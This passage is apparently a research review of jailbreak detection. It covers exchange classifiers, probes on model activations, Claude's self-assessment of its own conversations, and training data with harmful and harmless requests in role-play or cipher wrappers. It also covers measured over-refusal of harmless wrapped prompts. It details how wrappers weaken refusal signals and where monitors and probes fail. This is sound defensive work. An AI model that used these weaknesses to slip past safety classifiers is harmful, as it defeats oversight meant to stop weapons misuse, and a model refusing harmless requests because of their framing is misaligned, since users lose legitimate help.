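The final version's first stage is a probe, which adds almost no compute because it reuses the guarded model's activations. It sent about 5.5% of traffic on to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

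| System | Computing cost, with the separate checks as 100% | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer checks | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak is "serious" here if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. To count, an answer had to contain at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer.

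Serious jailbreaks were rare, so the table is weaker evidence for the exchange classifier than it appears from the rates. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the separate checks and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. If the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. The later systems make chance a less likely explanation, with 6 serious jailbreaks in 767,000 attempts between them. However, they used newer classifiers, and the testers faced some different questions. The effort required is another sign of improvement. Four jailbreaks got the system with separate checks to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work each. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

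The final system refused 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic. That figure includes any correct refusals, and nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, so the false-positive rate can hardly be higher than 0.05% and may be lower. Cunningham and colleagues compare the refusal rate with 0.38% for the original Constitutional Classifiers, but their own rebuilt version of that design refused only 0.073%. Most of the fall from 0.38% must therefore have come from something other than judging questions and answers together.

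These figures also apply to a narrow policy. A classifier that looks only for help with weapons of mass destruction can ignore most fiction, most medicine and nearly all cooking. One that covered fraud, harassment and self-harm would get many more doubtful cases, and the table doesn't show how often it would refuse them.

### The answering model's own assessment

In Anthropic's newest method, the guarded model, Claude, judges its own conversation. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

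This takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and still has the intermediate results in memory, so it only has to process the new instruction and write a few tokens. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, reports that it adds less than 2% to the computation. A separate model would have to process the whole conversation from scratch, along with the safety rules.

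On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that "a stronger prompted classifier" had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A prompted classifier is a generalist judge, so the 78% measures agreement with another model and equals the detection rate only if that model is always right. A harmful conversation that both miss doesn't affect the figure. A harmful conversation that only self-assessment flags counts as a false positive, assuming that Anthropic used the stronger classifier's labels for both rates.

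Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. But according to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained Claude to make these assessments by imitating a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had been given the full safety rules. If Claude's assessments were also scored against that model's, the 78% partly measures how well Claude learned to reproduce them, including their mistakes.

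A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for automatic refusals. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 1,000 conversations out of 100,000. Self-assessment would flag 780 of these and 990 of the remaining 99,000, so more than half of the conversations it flagged would be ones the stronger classifier had passed. By comparison, the final exchange system refused 50 queries in 100,000.

Anthropic instead runs self-assessment in the background. 凤凰网 reports that the system groups flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to the safety team. In one case, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. Grouping works well if errors are independent. With a 1% false-positive rate, an innocent account with 20 conversations in a day would then have about a one in a thousand chance of three or more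 flags. But errors caused by framing aren't independent. A crime novelist who spends the day on one book uses much the same framing in every conversation, so a classifier that wrongly flags the first will probably wrongly flag many of the others.

The timing also limits what self-assessment can prevent, because the user already has the answer by the time Claude assesses the conversation. Closing the account can still stop a fraud operation that needs thousands of answers, but it can't stop someone who needed only one. The exchange classifier addresses that second case.

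O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the method relies on the same model that the jailbreak has just persuaded. A small separate classifier may understand less, but it hasn't been playing the role the wrapper assigned to the main model. Testing this objection would require the detection rate among conversations in which a wrapper persuaded Claude to comply. The overall figure of 78% can also include flagged conversations in which Claude refused.

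In a test reported by 凤凰网, using self-assessment as a live block reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. The report's explanation is that attackers learn at once which prompts fail, so they can keep rephrasing. O'Shei's objection also predicts a weak result, since a prompt that persuades the model to answer might also persuade it that nothing was wrong. Running the assessment in the background removes the feedback, but it would not help if the wrapper still misleads the model about the conversation.

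## How a written rule and transformed examples train a classifier

A classifier that is given the right text still has to learn which parts of it matter. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented case of how developers teach this. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one classifier for prompts and another for answers, both trained on examples that language models had written to fit a list of rules, the "constitution". Anthropic has since replaced the pair with an exchange classifier and a probe, but Cunningham and colleagues still use the 2025 method to produce training data.

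### An instruction about content and form

The input classifier is a language model that Sharma and colleagues trained for this one task. It reads an instruction with the whole dialogue pasted in, including the system prompt, the text that a developer puts before the user's first message. The instruction ends with an unfinished sentence, "The dialog was", and the classifier predicts whether "harmful" or "not harmful" comes next. The published version covers chemical weapons and contains these rules:

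| Rule | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Flag any turn that requests or provides information useful for causing widespread harm with chemical weapons | Content |
| Ignore harms that do not involve chemicals | Content |
| Flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, a new language or other encryption, whatever the message | Form |
| Flag a dialogue that is completely unintelligible | Form |
| Watch for harmful requests hidden in harmless text, role-play or obvious substitutions | Both |
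| Leave an ordinary recipe alone unless something about the request is strange | Both |
| Read the dialogue in the light of the system prompt, and check the system prompt itself | Both |

These rules allow the onion soup recipe in the ship's-cook story. They also allow a request for help with a bank robbery, with or without the story, because the policy covers only chemical harm. An attack detector with a broad definition might flag both requests when they are presented in the story. Under these rules, role-play might hide a harmful request, but the classifier needs some sign of that request to flag the prompt.

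Under the recipe rule, the classifier uses a request's form as evidence about its content. Sharma and colleagues note that an innocent conversation about a cake could in principle be a coded recipe for a weapon, and they tell the classifier to disregard this possibility unless the request looks strange. A cake recipe that calls for a gas mask should raise suspicion, because the odd detail suggests that "cake" means something else.

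The cipher rule, by contrast, applies even when the content is harmless. If a novelist teaches the model an invented language and asks for a love poem in it, the instruction requires the classifier to flag the prompt. Sharma and colleagues included the rule because their output classifier had no access to the prompt that explained a code.

An exchange classifier has access to that prompt, which weakens the case for the rule. But Cunningham and colleagues reuse input classifiers as exchange classifiers and still train them to block ciphers. They report that this training also helps with some disguised requests, which start to look like ciphers once the model begins to answer.

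Sharma and colleagues also gave the instruction to Claude 3.5 Sonnet without any further training. In other versions of this test, they let the model reason first or showed it 32 labelled examples. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than any of these versions and added fewer refusals on ordinary conversations, even though they were built from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Newer models would probably follow the instruction better, so the gap may have narrowed.

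### From rules to training examples

The constitution has a harmful list and a harmless list. The harmful list covers acquiring, making, preparing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemical agents, and evading the controls on them. The harmless list has three groups: ordinary chemistry, such as the chemistry of cooking; harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as making a fake ID; and everything else, such as making a sandwich.

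Some harmless entries reuse the vocabulary of the harmful list, which mentions access to chemical laboratories, purification and scaling up production. The harmless list includes access to a college laboratory, purification of natural gas and scaling up agricultural production. These entries were presumably meant to stop the classifier from treating a word like "purification" as a sign of a weapon.

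A language model then writes prompts for every rule. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, one trained to follow requests but not trained to refuse harmful ones. From the rule about the chemistry of cooking, it might write "Why do onions turn sweet when they brown?", with the label "harmless". The same model writes harmful and harmless answers for training the output classifier, and another model removes any refusals among them.

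Sharma and colleagues then transform these examples without changing their meaning. They translate them, paraphrase them, vary the system prompt, apply jailbreak techniques, and combine several of these changes. Each transformed example keeps its label. The question about onions could be translated into French, or rewritten so that the apprentice asks the ship's cook, and it would still be harmless.

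Copying the label is safe only if the transformed example still makes the same request. Sharma and colleagues saw requests change in a separate source of examples, automated red teaming, in which a language model invents long attacks from descriptions of known techniques. Many attacks got a harmful answer from the target model, but not to the original question. Training on these loosely related attacks lowered performance. Training on every attack that had produced a harmful answer also made the classifiers flag too many harmless prompts.

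The researchers had a model judge whether the answer to each attack overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer to the plain question. They discarded attacks that failed this check and used a similar check on their test prompts.

The training set also includes pools of harmless prompts that do not come from the rules. Anthropic collected these from outside contractors instead of from its customers' conversations.

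### Wrapping both harmful and harmless examples

Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests and puts half of each group into stories. Of the 1,000 stories, 500 contain a harmful request, so the classifier can't predict the label from the presence of a story and has to use the request itself.

If the developer wraps only the harmful requests in stories, all 500 stories have the label "harmful", and the rule "flag every story" makes no mistakes on them. A story is also easier to recognise than a dangerous request in its fourth paragraph, so the classifier will probably learn this rule first and then, with few errors left to correct, learn little about detecting the request itself.

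Bayes' rule makes this more precise. Let *r* be the request and *w* the wrapper, and suppose the developer's choice of wrapper depends on nothing except the label. Then

log [P(harmful | *r*, *w*) / P(harmless | *r*, *w*)] = log [P(harmful | *r*) / P(harmless | *r*)] + log [P(*w* | harmful) / P(*w* | harmless)].

The first term on the right is the evidence from the request, and the second is the evidence from the wrapper. If the developer wraps harmful and harmless requests equally often, the second ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the best possible classifier ignores the wrapper. If the developer never wraps a harmless request, that ratio's denominator is 0 and the wrapper counts as proof of harm.

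The balance has to hold for each kind of wrapper. If stories mostly surround harmful requests and stated professions mostly surround harmless ones, the classifier could use the kind of wrapper to guess the label, even if half the harmful examples and half the harmless ones have a wrapper. Ciphers are an exception because, under Anthropic's instruction, the classifier is supposed to flag any prompt that teaches the model a cipher, even if the request is harmless.

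It isn't clear how far the 2025 training data met this condition. Sharma and colleagues say they transformed their synthetic data, which included harmless examples, and trained an early prototype on augmented examples with both labels. They do not say which transformations they used on the harmless examples, or how often, and they withhold some details for security. They could have put both kinds of request into jailbreak templates, or translated and paraphrased the harmless ones and kept the templates for the harmful ones.

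The automated red-teaming data clearly did not meet the condition. Every attack in it was harmful, and the researchers balanced the attacks with a similar number of plain, harmless questions, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. This probably did little damage because the attacks and questions together generally made up less than 2% of the training examples. Sharma and colleagues dropped both from a later version because the harmless questions were too close to the harmful categories and made the data noisy.

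### How well the trained classifiers worked

Sharma and colleagues tested which parts of the recipe mattered by retraining the classifiers with one part changed and measuring how many attacks they caught at a fixed false-positive rate. Adding examples from the harmless rules to the general pool of harmless prompts improved robustness by more than 40%.

Harmless examples help a classifier catch attacks because they allow a lower threshold for blocking. A classifier trained without harmless questions about purification may give such a question a score of 0.7. Its developer then has to set the threshold above 0.7 to avoid blocking these questions, and an attack that scores 0.6 gets through. Leaving out any one of the three groups of harmless examples, not just ordinary chemistry, also hurt performance.

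Performance generally improved with more training data, more kinds of transformation and larger classifiers. All the input classifiers did worse on attacks that used unfamiliar transformations than on those that used familiar ones, but the gap was smaller for larger models, which had apparently learned to do more than recognise known wrappers.

The best classifiers were trained from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistant training teaches a model an idea of harm that may differ from the constitution's. For example, an assistant may have learned to treat all talk of explosives as dangerous, while this constitution covers only chemical weapons. Starting from a helpful-only assistant also gave worse results than starting from the base model.

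The main automated test used 5,681 jailbreak attempts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. None of the transformations in this set had appeared in the training data, and some attempts were designed to defeat classifiers. Anthropic reports that 86% of the attempts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, compared with 4.4% when both classifiers were added. The researchers also used their jailbreak dataset to choose the thresholds, so the 4.4% figure may be slightly optimistic.

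Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants to attack the earlier prototype, which had a broader constitution, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. They estimate that 183 people actively took part and spent about 4,700 hours in total. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's. Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak, though this may have been in a later programme.

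The researchers then took a random 10% of the participants' prompts and ran them against different defences:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with ordinary safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The input classifier therefore stopped about six in seven of the attacks that got past safety training. The success rates without classifiers are low because participants often changed a question's meaning to avoid the classifiers, so even a model that complied did not give the answer they needed.

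A more serious reason for caution is that this prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A classifier that flags so much will stop many attacks even if it can't distinguish them from harmless requests. However, an improved version with the same constitution did even better on these prompts while refusing less than 2% of ordinary traffic, so heavy flagging cannot explain all of the protection. The improved version did have an advantage, because the participants had not been attacking it.

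Both tests consist of harmful requests. Their results cannot show whether a classifier behaves like P or Q from the invented example, even when combined with the refusal rates on ordinary traffic.

Indirect evidence suggests that the newer classifiers don't flag every jailbreak template they see. Cunningham and colleagues set most of these classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) found 8,981 jailbreak prompts in WildChat, or roughly 0.9% of it. Presumably few of these were about weapons of mass destruction, so most would count as harmless under Anthropic's policy. If the calibration sample contained jailbreak prompts at the same rate, the classifiers must have let through at least eight in nine of them.

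### Training data with harmless requests in jailbreak form

Jiang and colleagues also built a public training set, WildJailbreak, that covers all four cells of the grid, with 50,050 plain harmful prompts, 50,050 plain harmless ones, 82,728 wrapped harmful ones and 78,706 wrapped harmless ones. Harmful prompts make up 50% of the plain prompts and 51% of the wrapped ones, so knowing whether a prompt is wrapped barely helps predict its label.

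To build the wrappers, GPT-4 listed the techniques in real users' jailbreaks from two collections of chat logs, and the researchers grouped these techniques into 5,688 clusters. Language models then rewrote each plain request, harmful or harmless, with between two and seven randomly chosen techniques. For harmful requests, the researchers also removed rewrites that had drifted off topic or were no longer harmful.

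Jiang and colleagues trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to see what each part of the data contributed. They trained every version on 300,000 ordinary instructions, and most also on some part of WildJailbreak. They then tested the versions on 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts in jailbreak form.

| Safety data added | Harmful wrapped prompts that succeeded | Harmless wrapped prompts refused |
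|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain, both labels | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Wrapped, harmful only | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| Plain and wrapped, harmful only | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Wrapped, both labels | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 1.6% |

When all the wrapped examples were harmful, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests in wrappers, as expected from the argument about wrapping. Adding wrapped harmless examples cut that share to 2.8%, and the success rate of harmful prompts rose by only 1.5 percentage points. The 300,000 ordinary instructions had not prevented the refusals, so a large pool of plain harmless prompts, like the one in Anthropic's recipe, is no substitute for harmless prompts in wrappers.

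XSTest, a common test for excessive refusals, would not have revealed the problem. Its harmless questions have no wrappers, and the model trained on only wrapped harmful examples refused 7.2% of them, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all four kinds.

Plain examples are still necessary. After training on wrapped examples of both labels but no plain ones, 20.8% of a set of plain harmful requests succeeded, compared with 3.1% after training on both wrapped and plain examples of each label. Learning to find a harmful request inside a story apparently doesn't fully teach a model to refuse the same kind of request when it is stated plainly.

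These were chat models that learned to refuse, and a separate classifier might respond differently. But a classifier could learn the same shortcut, since it also learns from labelled prompts in which the wrapper may predict the label.

Rao and colleagues trained *WildGuard*, a separate classifier, in the same year and used the same method to make its balanced set of wrapped prompts. Most of its plain synthetic prompts were harmful, which could have taught it to treat plain prompts as suspicious. Another 9,491 mostly harmless prompts from human annotators largely corrected this imbalance. If all of these count as plain, 55% of the plain prompts were harmful, compared with 50% of the wrapped ones.

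Wrappers affected *WildGuard* much less than they affected older classifiers. Its F1 score was 91.7 on plain prompts and 85.5 on wrapped ones, while Llama Guard 2's fell from 85.6 to 46.1. When Rao and colleagues left the synthetic wrapped prompts out of the training data, *WildGuard*'s score on wrapped prompts dropped to 77.1. They removed harmful and harmless ones together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

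Rao and colleagues also used *WildGuard* to filter the prompts and answers of the chat model Tulu 2. On the wrapped test prompts from WildJailbreak, the filter cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 79.8% to 2.4%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from none to 0.4%, or one in 250. The stricter version of Aegis-Guard, a competing classifier, let 12.4% of the harmful prompts succeed and raised refusals of harmless ones to 16.0%.

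*WildGuard* behaves much like classifier Q on this test, which is strong evidence that it responds to the request. But the test prompts came from the same rewriting method as its training prompts, so the wrappers were familiar in kind. Anthropic's 5,681 attempts used unfamiliar transformations but included no harmless requests. A convincing test of whether a classifier has learned to ignore wrappers needs both unfamiliar transformations and harmless requests.

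Cunningham and colleagues suggest, as future work, synthetic examples that target the intended decision boundary. Harmless prompts wrapped in jailbreak framing would be an obvious candidate. However, Anthropic's experience with noisy red-teaming data suggests caution, because an example near the boundary helps only if its label is correct, and labels are hardest to get right there.

### Training on pairs of prompts

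Another way to use such data is to train on comparisons between prompts. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) start with a sentence encoder, a small model that turns text into a vector, or list of numbers. They then adjust the encoder so that two prompts get similar vectors if both are harmful or both are harmless, and different vectors otherwise.

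Let *s*ₚ be the similarity of a pair with the same label and *s*ₙ the similarity of a pair with different labels. Training minimises

log(1 + Σ exp[λ(*s*ₙ − *s*ₚ)]),

where the sum runs over every combination of the two kinds of pair in a batch and λ sets how strongly the differences count. The loss is high when prompts with different labels are more alike than prompts with the same label.

Next, Qiu and Li group the harmful vectors into clusters and do the same for the harmless ones. The centre of each cluster is a "prototype". A new prompt gets a score from its distance *d*ₕ to the nearest harmful prototype and its distance *d*ᵦ to the nearest harmless one:

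score = exp(−*d*ₕ/*T*) / [exp(−*d*ₕ/*T*) + exp(−*d*ᵦ/*T*)].

*T* controls how sharply the score responds to the difference between the two distances. With *T* = 0.1, for example, a prompt at distance 0.2 from the harmful prototype and 0.5 from the harmless one scores about 0.95.

For WildJailbreak, Qiu and Li trained the encoder and built the prototypes on 6,000 wrapped prompts and no plain ones. The wrapper is therefore a poor guide for the encoder, since a story that appears in both a harmful and a harmless prompt gives no reason to move their vectors apart. On 12,006 other wrapped prompts, the method flagged 95.3% of the harmful ones and 4.9% of the harmless ones. This puts the content effect at about 90 percentage points, although the two groups did not have identical wrappers.

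Training the encoder accounts for most of the prototype method's success. Without it, accuracy was 16.5 points lower. An ordinary classifier using the same trained encoder scored 95.5%, compared with 95.2% for prototypes, but it needed another 36,000 labelled examples. Llama Guard 3 scored 71.2%, but this comparison is less informative because Meta had not trained it on this dataset or its definition of harm.

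Qiu and Li also tried teaching the encoder to separate different kinds of harm. On the *WildGuard* data, five rounds of this training lowered the prototype method's accuracy from 94.1% to 91.2%. The encoder became better at sorting harmful prompts into groups but worse at separating them from harmless ones.

The method did much worse on unfamiliar data. Qiu and Li trained it on each of four datasets in turn and tested it on the other three. Its accuracy averaged 68%, excluding the two training and test combinations that shared some prompts. The datasets differ in their wrappers, their format and what they count as harmful, so unfamiliar wrappers are only one possible cause.

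One of these datasets shows that a classifier can learn shortcuts other than the wrapper. It consists of conversations, many of which use word-substitution ciphers. After training on this dataset, the prototype method flagged none of its 168 harmless conversations with ordinary vocabulary but 45% of the 160 with harmful or toxic vocabulary, when it read the user's messages together. To keep a classifier from relying on vocabulary, developers would need to balance the vocabulary of harmful and harmless examples as carefully as the wrappers.

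## What probes read inside a model when a request is wrapped

Probes can learn the same shortcuts as other classifiers, although their input looks more promising than plain text. They read the activations of the guarded model, which has already interpreted the prompt to some extent. The ship's-cook story and a one-line request for onion soup share few words, but a model that treats both as requests for a recipe might represent them similarly. How much a probe benefits from this depends on which tokens it reads and on its training examples.

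### How a probe computes a score

A language model gives each token of a prompt a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and revises the list layer by layer. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron processes each token separately. The hidden state for "soup" can therefore reflect "onion" before it and the whole story before that, but nothing later in the prompt.

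A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, plus a constant. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, the weights were 2 and −1, and the constant was −4. A prompt with the state (3, 1) would score 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, which the function σ converts to a 0.73 probability that the prompt is harmful. A prompt with the state (1, 2) would score −4, a probability of 0.02. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training the probe adjusts its weights and constant until harmful examples score higher than harmless ones, and leaves the language model unchanged.

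The probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far a prompt lies along it. This direction may not represent harm. If the harmful training examples are also longer or ruder than the harmless ones, a direction for length or rudeness would fit the labels too.

### The last token or every token

A last-token probe uses one hidden state, usually from a single layer. Wu and Wei read this state at the end of the template that surrounds the user's message, just before the answer begins, because earlier positions can't reflect the whole prompt. On a task about true and false statements, the best layer was 64% to 80% of the way through each Qwen2.5 model.

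The all-layer streaming probe, which Cunningham and colleagues developed at Anthropic, scores every token and uses all layers at once. For a 7-billion-parameter model it has 100,352 weights, compared with 3,584 for the last-token probe. On a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, it still needs only about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, several orders of magnitude fewer than a small separate classifier.

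Scores for single tokens are erratic, so the streaming probe smooths them. In Wu and Wei's version, the smoothed score at token *t* is

*s*ₜ = (2/17)*z*ₜ + (15/17)*s*ₜ₋₁,

where *z*ₜ is the raw score. The score for the whole text is the highest smoothed score from the 16th token onwards.

Suppose the ship's-cook story runs to 1,000 tokens, and the apprentice's question about how to poison a rival takes up eight of them. If those eight tokens score +6 each and the others −4 each, the smoothed score rises from −4 to about +2.3 by the end of the question, and its maximum stays there however long the story continues. The average over all the tokens would be −3.9. A single alarming word at +6 would raise the smoothed score only to −2.8.

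Taking the maximum therefore suits a short payload in a long wrapper. But every extra sentence adds another chance of a false alarm, and a later explanation cannot lower a score that an earlier passage has raised. If a forum moderator pastes in an insult and then asks whether it breaks the rules, the probe may have flagged the message before it reaches the question. A last-token probe can take the explanation into account, but only if the guarded model has carried the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

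In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained last-token probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on other harmful requests, presented first plainly and then inside public jailbreak templates.

| Prompts flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Harmful, wrapped | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest questions | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

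The wrapper effect for harmful payloads was therefore −8 to −31 percentage points. Giving the probes 16 times as many internal dimensions improved Llama's slightly and made OLMo's worse. The evidence of harm was still present earlier in the prompt. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed jailbreaks, and the same probe flagged all of them when he applied it to the request's own tokens.

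Taking the highest score over all tokens flagged every jailbreak, but also every harmless XSTest question. These probes had been trained only on last tokens, so their scores elsewhere were unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues train the streaming probe on smoothed scores throughout the text and give the highest-scoring passages the most weight. A harmless training example with one alarming passage therefore trains the probe to lower its score for such passages. The researchers found that combining smoothing and weighting worked best, and that probes did worse with fewer layers.

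Doda also modelled how the hidden states change over the user's message. He fitted one statistical model to plain harmful prompts and another to plain harmless ones, then checked which model made a new sequence more likely. This method flagged 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and 6% to 15% of the XSTest questions. The large apparent improvement may not hold for harmless prompts with a wrapper, because the test included none. Long, strange prompts might fit the model of harmful prompts better, whatever they ask for.

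### Where role-play weakens the signal

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, investigated why an answering model stops refusing when a request comes inside a role-play. They paired harmful requests from two public benchmarks with harmless requests on the same topic and in the same form, and put both into four wrappers. They tested four models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Depending on the model and benchmark, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the harmful requests without a wrapper and 0% to 10.4% with one.

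To measure what happened inside the models, the researchers averaged the hidden states for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for the harmless ones. For plain prompts this gives a vector **r**, and for wrapped prompts a vector **δ**. These are the content effects *c* − *a* and *d* − *b* from the two-by-two grid, measured in hidden states instead of flag rates. The projection score compares them:

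ρ = (**δ** · **r**) / (‖**r**‖² + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A score near 1 means that the wrapped contrast is as strong as the plain one along the same direction, and a score near 0 means that little of it remains. For example, if **r** is (4, 0) and **δ** is (3, 2), the score is 12/16 = 0.75. If **δ** is (0.4, 1), the score is 0.1.

The study's two measures apply this formula at different positions. "Harmfulness retention" uses the tokens of the request, and "refusal transfer" uses the tokens that introduce the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated both for requests that a model refused without a wrapper. On one benchmark, in the later layers of three models, retention was 0.75 to 0.80 when the wrapper stopped the model from refusing, but transfer was only 0.09 to 0.14. When the model still refused, transfer was 0.26 to 0.30. The models apparently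 still distinguished harmful from harmless requests while processing them, but much less of that distinction reached the tokens that introduce the answer.

Changing the hidden states at that point also changed the models' behaviour. When the researchers added back the difference between the plain and wrapped contrasts, refusals rose to 100% under some settings. They computed the difference from the same requests they tested it on, so the figure is optimistic, but the result supports the idea that these states influence refusal.

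The researchers then divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario and a suffix containing the task and rules. They tested all eight combinations of these parts, including none. On average, the scenario and the suffix each did more to produce harmful answers when the other was present.

The same dependence appeared in the hidden states. In Llama, shifting the states to counteract the scenario raised the refusal rate by 59.2 percentage points when the wrapper had no persona and by 18.8 points when it had one. In Gemma, the corresponding increases were similar, at 74.6 and 79.9 points. A probe that learns how one combination of parts changes the hidden states may therefore do worse on another combination, at least in some models.

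This study examined the answering model's refusals and did not train a separate classifier, but its results fit Doda's. A last-token probe trained on plain prompts relies on a contrast that role-play weakens at the last token. A streaming probe can also read the request itself, where most of the contrast remains. Neither study shows that a last-token probe must fail. The projection score measures only the direction that separates plain prompts, and a probe trained on wrapped prompts could learn a different one. Averages also don't show how much individual prompts vary, and even a small contrast can separate two groups that vary little.

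In every model except Gemma, the plain prompts included a short system message that the wrapped ones lacked, which complicates the comparison between them. Gemma showed the same pattern, so the system message probably does not explain the result.

The wrappers could also elicit harmful answers when the request was harmless. With one wrapper's scenario and suffix, 31.4% of Llama's answers to the harmless requests contained harmful assistance, and only 14.3% were useful. The contrast between harmful and harmless requests may have shrunk at the start of the answer partly because Llama was about to write similar things in both cases. A classifier would have been right to flag some of these supposedly harmless prompts, since the wrapper itself contained a harmful request.

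### When a probe learns phrasing instead of harm

An ordinary probe may miss a harm signal even when the signal persists at the request. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained last-token probes on pairs of public datasets, one harmful and one harmless. Accuracy on new prompts from the same two datasets was above 98% for almost every combination, but it fell sharply on unfamiliar datasets.

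For this test, the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones came from one of two other sets. Across seven models, the probes detected between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. Detection did not reliably improve with model size. On Dolly, another set of everyday instructions, the probes correctly classified 79.2% to 95.2% of prompts as harmless.

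Wang and colleagues then looked for what the probes had learned instead. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on familiar data, so classifying these datasets did not require understanding harm. Next, they used GPT-4o to replace the harmful parts of requests with innocent ones while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged most of these harmless versions as harmful, classifying only 8% to 37% of them correctly.

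When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to remove the original phrasing, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. The probes had evidently treated the phrasing as a sign of harm. They also relied on vocabulary and flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest questions. Using a different layer or a more complex classifier did not fix the problem.

Some of the substitutions may have produced odd sentences, because the researchers asked for replacement words that sounded like the originals. One of their examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Odd wording could have confused the probes, but it doesn't easily explain the failures on HarmBench and AdvBench, which GPT-4o had not edited.

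The training data explains much of this. It included no harmless requests phrased like those in the harmful dataset, so phrasing predicted the label, just as a story does when a developer wraps only harmful examples in stories. Grammar may also have contributed to the failures on unfamiliar data. One of the harmful training sets consists of questions, while the harmless requests from Alpaca are mostly instructions. AdvBench's harmful requests are also instructions, so a probe that associated questions with harm would classify them as harmless.

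The models did much better than the probes when the researchers asked them directly whether a prompt was harmful. Three of them classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts correctly on two harmful and two harmless datasets, which included HarmBench and AdvBench. They could therefore recognise the harmful requests that the probes missed. But these datasets didn't include XSTest or the rewritten requests, so the comparison doesn't show how well the models would handle misleading vocabulary or phrasing.

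*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports more mixed results. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, its probes clearly did better than a classifier based on words alone. On an independent set, much of this advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset also did not transfer to another.

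### Harmful and harmless twins in the same wrapper

Wu and Wei built their training data to remove these shortcuts. Claude rewrote harmful requests from 31 public sources in the words of an ordinary user, then wrote a harmless version of each that kept as many of the same words as possible. For example, one harmful request is about which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless version replaces the notes with stage money. The median pair differs in seven words.

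While Claude wrote the pairs, a program counted words that kept appearing on only one side, so that later pairs could use them on the other. Some imbalance remained even after further editing. Pairs with "never" only on the harmful side outnumbered pairs with it only on the harmless side by 7,377, out of more than half a million pairs in total. A probe could do slightly better by relying on such words. A separate check flagged the labels of 5.26% of the pairs as possibly wrong, but the researchers kept these pairs in the data.

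For the jailbreak task, the researchers put both twins in the same wrapper, chosen from the 261, and followed each with the same refusal from the assistant. A probe that reacted only to wrappers would therefore score no better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5. They trained probes on 20 base models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples, and tested them on 36,000 other examples.

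They define a probe's error as 1 − AUROC, so a perfect probe has an error of 0. With plenty of labels, the error follows

*E*(*N*) = *A* *N*^(−α),

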